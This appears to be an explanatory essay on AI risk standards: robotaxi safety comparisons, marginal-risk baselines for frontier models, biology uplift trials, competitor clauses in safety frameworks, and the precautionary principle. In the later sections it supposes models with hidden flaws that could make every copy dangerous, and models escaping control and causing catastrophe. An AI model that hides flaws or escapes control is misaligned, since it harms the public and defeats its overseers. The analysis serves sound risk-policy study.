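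The injury figures are harder to interpret because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in the state now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injuries. This is a good reason to doubt that empty seats explain the result. But a passenger cares about the risk of a whole trip, including the empty drive to the pickup point. If half of all miles are empty, an 82 percent reduction per mile becomes a 64 percent reduction per mile with a passenger. The fairest comparison would be with human taxi drivers, who also cover many miles without a passenger, but Waymo says no public data exist for it.

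For deaths, Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion, and a rough calculation supports this. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026 and says the records do not establish that Waymo caused any of the deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the 1.09 deaths figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the higher rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo would need to drive about 350 million miles in total without a fourth fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower than the human one.

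Other evidence makes it likely that the cars prevent deaths. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than data on actual road deaths, but the large reduction in serious injuries also suggests that the cars prevent deaths.

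### When a safer car still poses an unreasonable risk

The main rival to positive risk balance is absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen trace this standard to ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, which defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Under positive risk balance, a company adds up all harms and compares totals. The car industry normally applies the rival standard to each hazard separately, so engineers must reduce every one to a reasonable level and can't use good performance elsewhere to excuse a known defect.

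Koopman and Widen list incidents that a comparison of crash rates would mostly leave out. One robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over. Others drove into wet concrete or pulled emergency tape down the street. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may avoid a crash and still cause a death in a burning building, but that death would not appear in the car's safety record.

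California applied this kind of standard to Waymo in November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles must find that a driverless car poses no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a permit, although Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define the phrase. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

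The ban is consistent with the crash statistics. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, so its 82 percent reduction is little help in judging the roads where the problem arose. The department had restricted freeway driving after similar incidents in May, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that it acted again because the cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective action. When a defect persists after a repair, that is a good reason to pause driving and investigate, regardless of the average crash rate.

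Supporters of positive risk balance can object that the ban may cause injuries, since some passengers will travel the same freeways with human drivers. They would be right if Waymo is as much safer than human drivers on freeways as it is on city streets, but it has driven too few freeway miles to show this. Absence of unreasonable risk also has a serious weakness, because the phrase is undefined and a regulator can use it to approve or reject almost anything.

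The two standards work better together. The comparison shows whether a car does less harm in total, and the review of each hazard finds defects that a low total would hide. Waymo uses both. It says its crash data do not establish that its cars are "safe enough", and that it judges whether they are before each software release with a safety case, much like the one Google DeepMind makes for its models.

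### Whether to deploy early or wait

A company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers could release them now or keep improving them. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared these options in many simulated futures. In most, releasing cars that were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early cars prevent deaths while better ones are still in development, and experience on the road can speed up that development.

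Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars could do half of all driving. If those cars were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save 2,000 lives a year, so waiting five years for even safer cars would mean 10,000 more deaths.

Koopman and Wagner point out that RAND's model assumed everyone knew how safe the cars were on the day of release. If a company expected its cars to be 10 percent safer than human drivers but they were actually 10 percent more dangerous, 2,000 extra people would die each year until someone noticed. The argument for early deployment still holds if regulators can detect such a mistake quickly and withdraw the cars, so it depends on good monitoring.

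Public reaction is a bigger problem for the argument. Teoh and colleagues recall that single crashes brought down two driverless programmes, Uber's after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 and Cruise's after the dragging incident. If early deployment leads to a backlash, the safer cars may arrive later. In the example above, cars that were 90 percent safer would save 18,000 lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean 36,000 more deaths. Releasing the first cars five years early would then be a mistake if the chance of causing such a delay were above 28 percent.

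Surveys suggest the public would set a much higher standard than RAND's. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents found the risk tolerable only if self-driving cars were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

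By Waymo's figures, its cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 19 times fewer serious ones. The cars would meet the survey's lower standard but not its higher one.

People may have poor reasons for wanting self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Many drivers think they are better than average, so a car that only beats the average seems to them worse than their own driving. But some of the demand is sensible. Pedestrians do not choose to share the road with robotaxis, and Starr's work on voluntary and involuntary risk found that people want more protection from dangers they did not choose. A margin also allows for errors in the comparison. If the true human crash rate might be half the measured one, a car should appear at least twice as safe as human drivers before anyone concludes that it is safer.

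Requiring self-driving cars to be 100 times safer is harder to defend, because people would keep dying in ordinary crashes while companies tried to meet that standard. The survey is better evidence of what would keep public trust than of what would save the most lives. A regulator has to consider both, because self-driving cars can't save lives if the public rejects them.

### Medicine and other repeated tasks

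The human comparison suits any task that people already do many times and whose results can be counted, such as reading medical scans. Mistakes in reading scans are much more common than deaths on the road, so a trial can be far smaller than one for self-driving cars. Suppose radiologists miss 20 percent of cancers and an AI system misses 10 percent. A trial with about 200 cancers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, each group would need about 40,000 women, which would make for a large but feasible trial.

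A hospital applying this test to an AI system that reads scans would face the same hidden choices. It could compare the system with a leading specialist, an average doctor, or no doctor at all, which may be the real alternative in a poor district. It would also have to decide how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found, since a system that labelled every scan suspicious would miss no cancers but be useless.

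Sometimes a fixed limit works better. In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of an AI system that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, without a doctor interpreting the images. They tested it in primary care clinics, where few doctors examine the retina closely, so there was no obvious human rate to beat. Instead, the researchers decided in advance that the system had to detect more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. It detected 87.2 percent and cleared 90.7 percent.

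Medicine also shows how copying a system changes its risk. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of adopting a bad habit that harms 100 patients. On average, 100 patients are harmed each year, usually by one or two doctors. If one AI model with the same chance of developing an equivalent fault replaces all the doctors, the average is still 100 patients a year, but the fault harms 100,000 people at once, about once in a thousand years. A test that compares averages would rate the two equally safe, even though their societal risk is very different. The model would also appear to have a perfect record in nearly every year.

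On a small scale, driverless cars already fail in the same way at the same time, which human drivers rarely do. The three cars that entered the construction zone near Burlingame were running the same company's software. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped together because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network.

### Why the test fails for a single global catastrophe

A regulator who tried to apply positive risk balance to catastrophic AI risk would first need a human rate to match. Drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles, but there is no known rate at which humans cause extinction. One possible substitute is the risk humanity faces without advanced AI, such as from nuclear war or engineered diseases. If AI added 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction and removed 2 points from other causes, the balance would be positive. The reasoning is coherent,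 but both numbers would come from expert judgment, so the comparison would lose the main advantage it has for cars, which is that crashes can be counted. AI companies more often compare a new model with existing tools and rival models, a different baseline that has its own problems.

The regulator would also need many trials. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that a new model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. At ten comparable releases a year, that would take 3,000 years. The models would also have to be alike, but each new one differs from the last in ways that may affect how dangerous it is. The first catastrophe could also be severe enough to make further trials impossible.

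Counting conversations instead of releases does not solve this, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would make every copy dangerous under some condition that has not yet occurred. After a billion safe conversations, that chance is still 1 percent, because none of them tested the flaw. But an analyst who treated those conversations as independent trials would put the risk below three in a billion per conversation.

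A model could therefore outperform people at every measurable task and still do more expected harm than good. If AI doctors saved 10,000 more lives a year than human doctors, they would easily pass the human comparison. But if the same model also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, it would cause an expected 800,000 or so deaths a year, and its performance as a doctor would not reveal that risk.

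## Counting only the risk that a new AI model adds

AI companies usually compare a general-purpose model with what people could already do without it, because it does not replace one kind of worker. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. A chatbot that gives a criminal instructions they could find in a library adds little risk. A marginal-risk test can approve a model that slightly increases total harm, whereas positive risk balance requires a driverless car to reduce it.

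### The case for the comparison

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run, should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond existing technology. Critics had warned that these models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the information was already on the internet, and that a lack of information might not be what stops attackers. Existing defences can also limit the added risk. For example, an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

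To judge what a new model adds to a risk, analysts first need to identify the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model. They can then assess the added risk, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse left out part of this work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline.

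Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models as well. But they judged that the models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people with no special skill could now make them of a specific person. Their conclusion about software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Claude Mythos Preview put that assumption in doubt two years later, so an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

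Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Researchers can test whether people with a model do better at a task than people without one, but they can't run a trial to find the yearly chance of a biological attack.

### One model against four baselines

How much risk a new model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores of Beam, an open-weight model, on a written test about laboratory work with dangerous human viruses. A regulator could, for example, block any model that scored more than five percentage points above the baseline on this test.

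| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Result for Beam |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | What AI has added in total | Unknown, because the test examines the model alone |
| The developer's last model | What has changed since the last release | None, because Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model |
| Human experts | Whether a model knows what scarce specialists know | Fails: 61%, against a median below 31% |
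| The best rival open model tested | What this release adds to models people can already download | Passes: 61%, against 60.7% |

Reflection used the last of these baselines. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating is fair given the scores, but it doesn't reflect the fact that all 13 models in the comparison beat the experts, with scores from 48.3 to 61 percent. Beating experts on a written test doesn't prove that Beam is dangerous, because such a test cannot show whether a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory.

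Other companies use different baselines. Amazon's 2025 framework compares its models with public research and tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's also includes open-weight models already available. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Two companies could therefore report "low marginal risk" and mean different things.

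### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured added risk directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus.

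Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

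The models may still have added meaningful risk. In the invented example earlier, the regulator allowed a model to raise an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to at most 1.1 percent. If the 1.4-fold estimate applied to that attack, the chance would rise to 1.4 percent, four times the permitted increase. At the top of the estimate's range, the increase would be 16 times what the regulator allowed, while at the bottom the model would make attackers less likely to succeed.

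Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or completed programming tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The most likely reason for the gap is that laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, which written advice only partly replaces. The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about real attacks, but slower. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers have released much stronger models since.

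### When a rival releases a similar model

In October 2025, at least six of the 13 developers with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Some of these frameworks let a company relax its own safeguards:

- OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may do so if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.
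- Google DeepMind's says it may adjust security if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks the company down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.
- Meta's counts a model as a critical risk only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model".

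Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic has now reversed the arrangement, so that some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are also following its industry-wide recommendations. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit what it cannot do alone than to leave promises in place that it would break, but worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

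The argument for these clauses is sensible. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a second model may greatly inconvenience its honest users and prevent very little harm. But to rely on this argument, a company must know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and outsiders often cannot see either. Williams and colleagues add that attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is unlikely to be met, because two models may have complementary strengths.

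The argument does not work for accidents at all. Suppose a rival's model has weak safeguards and a million users, and its medical advice seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or ten people. If a company with 100 million users copied those safeguards, it could seriously harm 1,000 more people.

Meta's test also has a logical problem. If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so withholding only one would not prevent the disaster. Neither model therefore counts as critical, even though withholding both would prevent the disaster. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines. Each mine owner could argue that the others would have caused the disease anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

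A company might relax its safeguards because it expects rivals to release something dangerous soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

### How small increases add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, because every release raises the level of risk against which the next is compared.

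Suppose a regulator lets each release add 5 percent to the risk left by the one before. After ten releases, the risk is 1.05^10, or 1.63 times the original. After 40 releases, which several companies could together reach in a year or two, it is about seven times the original. The risk can reach this level without any company breaking the rule or anyone deciding that the total is acceptable.

Not every model would use its full allowance, and better defences could lower the baseline between releases. But the most dangerous available model can change quickly. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested in July 2026 that open models might be only three to five months behind closed ones. A company that released a dangerous new ability behind strong safeguards could soon point to an open model with the same ability and argue that its own safeguards no longer mattered.

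Open-weight releases also make the increase hard to reverse, because a company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but they reject this comparison as the test for open-weight releases because risk could grow exponentially.

### A frozen baseline and a cap on the total

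One fix is to measure every model's added risk from the same fixed date, as Anthropic does for novel weapons, using 2023. If the regulator above measured the 5 percent limit from the original risk, the first release would pass and the second would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 10.25 percent.

A frozen baseline can block a model that adds almost no risk beyond that of models people can already download, so the public loses the benefits and gains little safety. It also becomes harder to test against as AI spreads. Hong and colleagues' trial blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four of the 76 people in that group still reported using them occasionally.

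Companies could report both figures. The comparison with today's tools shows what withholding one model would achieve, while the comparison with 2023 shows how much danger AI has added so far. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a key aim of Anthropic's risk reports is to be candid about a model's total risk even where its marginal risk is small.

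A regulator could also cap the total risk added by all AI models. Suppose the cap is an increase of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a major biological attack. If existing models already add 0.8 in 1,000, a new model that adds 0.3 in 1,000 would fail, even though it would have passed if it had come first. The regulator would then have to ration the remaining 0.2 in 1,000 or make older models safer. A cap would stop small increases from slowly adding up to a large one, but it requires an estimate of total risk, and companies use marginal risk to avoid having to make that estimate.

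### Why loss of control has no baseline

For dangers that existed before AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgment to estimate the risk without language models, then works out how much risk the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline. The chance of losing control of advanced AI was zero before it existed, so the marginal risk measured from that point equals the total risk.

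Comparing a model with rivals' models doesn't help much either when the risk is that the model escapes control. The argument for relaxing safeguards against misuse is that an attacker who cannot use one model will use another. But each model that might escape control adds its own risk to the risk from existing models. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1.99 percent, nearly double the risk from one model alone.

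When the risks are very high, the same arithmetic makes each company look less responsible for the danger. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. It considers three developers, each with an independent 80 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2 percent with all three developers and 96 percent with two. Each developer could truthfully say that it added only 3.2 percentage points, even though its own system would probably cause a catastrophe.

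Some people defend a careful company's work on advanced AI by arguing that it improves the odds of a good outcome, which would make the work's marginal risk negative. That could be true, but tests of the company's models cannot establish it, because it depends on what rivals and governments would do if the company stopped.

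## The precautionary principle and its record

Loss of control over an AI system has no historical baseline, and society might not survive the first mistake. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases, under which a lack of proof that something is harmful does not justify delaying protection against it. The idea comes from 1970s West Germany, where legislators restricted substances suspected of damaging the environment before scientists had conclusive evidence. European Union treaties now make it a basis of environmental policy.

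Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that regulators tend to err towards too little protection. A company can show what a restriction would cost it this year, while the people its product harms may not fall ill for decades and may never learn why. A rule that favours protection is meant to correct for this.

### From Rio to the burden of proof

Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is mild because a government may still decide that a measure costs too much.

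About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They called for precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The United Nations had gone further in 1982, when it declared in the World Charter for Nature that activities should not proceed if their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood".

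When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A chemical stays on sale if a regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but stays off the market if the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe. Most countries already put the burden on the manufacturer for new medicines.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would require near-certainty of safety only for activities that could cause global and irreversible ruin. They would leave local dangers to ordinary risk management.

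Every version of the precautionary principle has to specify how strong the evidence of danger must be, how serious the threat must be, and how strong the remedy should be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes this account to the economist Alan Randall.

| Version | Evidence needed | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Less than full scientific certainty | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Cost-effective measures |
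| Wingspread statement (1998) | Cause and effect not fully established | Any threat to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Effects not fully understood | Potential adverse effects on nature | The activity does not proceed |
| Taleb and colleagues (2014) | Suspicion of harm, without near-certainty of safety | Global, irreversible ruin | The activity does not proceed |

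A regulator who promises a "precautionary approach" to AI commits to very little without specifying what evidence would justify acting, what harm it aims to prevent, and how it would respond. The evidence could be a plausible argument or a laboratory trial, the harm could be 1,000 deaths or human extinction, and the response could be an extra month of testing or a permanent ban.

### Gardiner's case for maximin

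The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the principle a more exact form in 2006, using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should choose B.

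Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. Suppose that one option pays 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore defends it only under four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
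- The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The threat is realistic.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has almost no drawbacks and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every sensible rule recommends it, so such cases give no guidance for harder ones. The criticism is fair, but people who disagree about a ban can still use the conditions as a checklist to find out which one they disagree about.

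### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

AI comes close to meeting maximin's condition that probabilities be unknown. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. He also thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range. If every credible estimate were between 1 and 5 percent, for example, a regulator would have information that maximin does not use.

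The precautionary principle also requires the threat to be realistic. Hopster writes that scholars of the principle all seem to agree on this. AI probably meets this requirement, since many researchers take the danger seriously and companies such as Anthropic write policies to prevent it. However, there is no agreed test for telling realistic threats from far-fetched ones.

Human extinction is clearly an outcome that nobody could accept, but maximin also needs a safer alternative. These invented values show why that matters:

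| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep developing | +100 | −1,000 (extinction) |
| Worldwide ban that everyone obeys | +10 | 0 |
| One company stops and rivals continue | +80 | −1,000 (extinction) |

Maximin ranks the worldwide ban first. If the ban is unavailable, maximin ranks the other two options equally because they have the same worst outcome. It therefore gives a single company no reason to stop unless stopping removes the danger.

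The condition on gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Bostrom's argument about the daily death toll supports the same point, since a person with an incurable disease has every reason to care about a faster cure. If superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year, delaying it for five years would result in 50 million preventable deaths, and nobody could honestly claim to care little about preventing them.

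Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction would qualify, but this reading demands too much. It would require people to give up those 50 million lives to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, when the expected loss from that chance is eight lives among people now alive. Rejecting that trade requires at least a rough idea of the probability, and maximin was supposed to work without one.

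AI as a whole therefore fails Gardiner's test, but some uses may pass. For example, a company could stop a public chatbot from helping to redesign dangerous viruses. The probability that such help would lead to a pandemic is unknown, the worst outcome is intolerable, and most users would lose nothing from the restriction. The few scientists who need the help could apply for access. Maximin justifies narrow restrictions like this one better than it justifies a ban on all advanced AI.

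### Repeated gambles with ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that a society which keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. If each gamble has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 gambles and 95 percent after 30,000. If one gamble looks reasonable on its own, the same reasoning would justify the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

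The conclusion holds only if the risk does not shrink too quickly from one gamble to the next. If the first AI model had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and each later model carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many models followed. The argument is therefore strong against permanently accepting the same risk with every release, but it does not show that taking a single risk, or a series of rapidly shrinking ones, is always wrong.

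The precautionary principle also assumes that people can avoid ruin by declining to take a risk. Taleb and colleagues treat most natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived natural variations for more than three billion years, but nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have no such record. If advanced AI could reduce those dangers, both building it and refusing to build it would carry some risk of ruin, and a rule against all such risks would give no basis for choosing between them.

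Their distinction between local and global harm is more useful to a regulator. They consider nuclear power a limited danger because an accident mostly affects one region, but they want severe limits on genetically modified (GM) crops, which could spread through ecosystems worldwide. An analyst can study how far a failure could spread without knowing how likely it is. A failure in a diagnostic program that runs on one hospital's computers would probably stay local, while a failure in a widely used general-purpose model with permission to write and execute code could spread much further.

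### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a long drug trial protects patients from a dangerous drug, but patients may also die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A rule against any action that carries a possible risk would therefore forbid the trial too.

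A principle that acts on weak evidence of harm must also consider weak evidence that the precaution itself is harmful. For example, a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100. But regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites estimates that every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule might also have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. These estimates are disputed, and Sunstein does not endorse any of them.

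Some defenders reply that the principle applies only to the danger under discussion. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics takes a precaution against infection, even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this defence because there is no good reason to disregard a serious side effect. He also rejects requiring more evidence before the principle applies, since the evidence against the precaution might meet the higher standard too.

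Steel answers that precautions must be proportionate, which requires them to pass two tests. Under the first, consistency, a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it also recommends against. For example, a version that bans anything plausibly threatening many deaths cannot justify replacing nuclear plants with coal, because coal smoke also threatens many deaths. Under the second, efficiency, a regulator should choose the cheapest precaution that passes the first test. Steel adds that uncertainty must not excuse endless delay, so a regulator cannot keep asking for more studies while a serious threat grows.

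Consistency, which means applying the same rule to a ban as to the technology, prevents paralysis, but it makes the result depend on how a regulator defines harm. Suppose the rule is to ban anything that might kill 10,000 people. A ban on AI might also kill 10,000 people by delaying medical uses, so the rule cannot support it. If the rule covers only threats to humanity's survival, lost cures do not count against a ban, and the ban passes unless it might make extinction more likely.

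### A narrower rule for catastrophes

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but finds this form of precaution attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is very bad and fairly likely. In the second, it is unlikely but so bad that removing it is still worthwhile on average. In the third, the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, so that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

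Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already covers the first two situations. For the last, Sunstein (2024) suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by eliminating it. A regulator can often answer both questions without probabilities. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a country that could easily absorb the loss should not. A ban would make much more sense if the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss were $2 billion.

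This rule, which Sunstein calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, works well when either the possible harm or the possible benefit is small. With advanced AI, both may be enormous. Sunstein acknowledges that comparing the possible totals does not settle whether to proceed if the harms might include extinction, the benefits might reach trillions of dollars, and nobody knows the odds. His rule can still justify rejecting a particular AI project with a catastrophic worst case and a modest benefit.

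### When precaution came too late, and when it worked

Asbestos is the standard example of governments ignoring a warning. British factory inspectors reported the harmful effects of its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in commercial use until 1999. More than 2,000 people a year in Britain still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that is caused mainly by asbestos and can appear decades after exposure.

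Asbestos is a good case for the mild Rio version, because employers could have controlled the dust cheaply while scientists studied it. It is weaker evidence for a strong version, because for most of the twentieth century the problem was failure to act on existing evidence. By 1930, government investigators had already found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined.

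Governments acted sooner to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar) identifies the Vienna Convention of 1985 as the first treaty to mention precaution. Governments adopted the convention before the science was certain. Two years later they agreed to limit the gases, and they have since phased out almost all of them. The case fits Gardiner's conditions well because the possible damage was global and people gave up little once industry found substitutes. But no comparable substitute exists for everything that a superintelligent system might do.

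Steel reviewed cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated. When they did regulate, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most elaborate historical argument for the principle. The argument's weakness is that harm from excessive caution, such as deaths from a delayed drug, is hard to trace.

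### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union requires developers to obtain approval before they sell or plant a GM crop. It approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later judged this an undue delay. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain, although Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

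The caution probably did harm. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries, and Sunstein argues that blocking such crops mainly hurts poor people. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that GM food was more dangerous to eat than conventional food.

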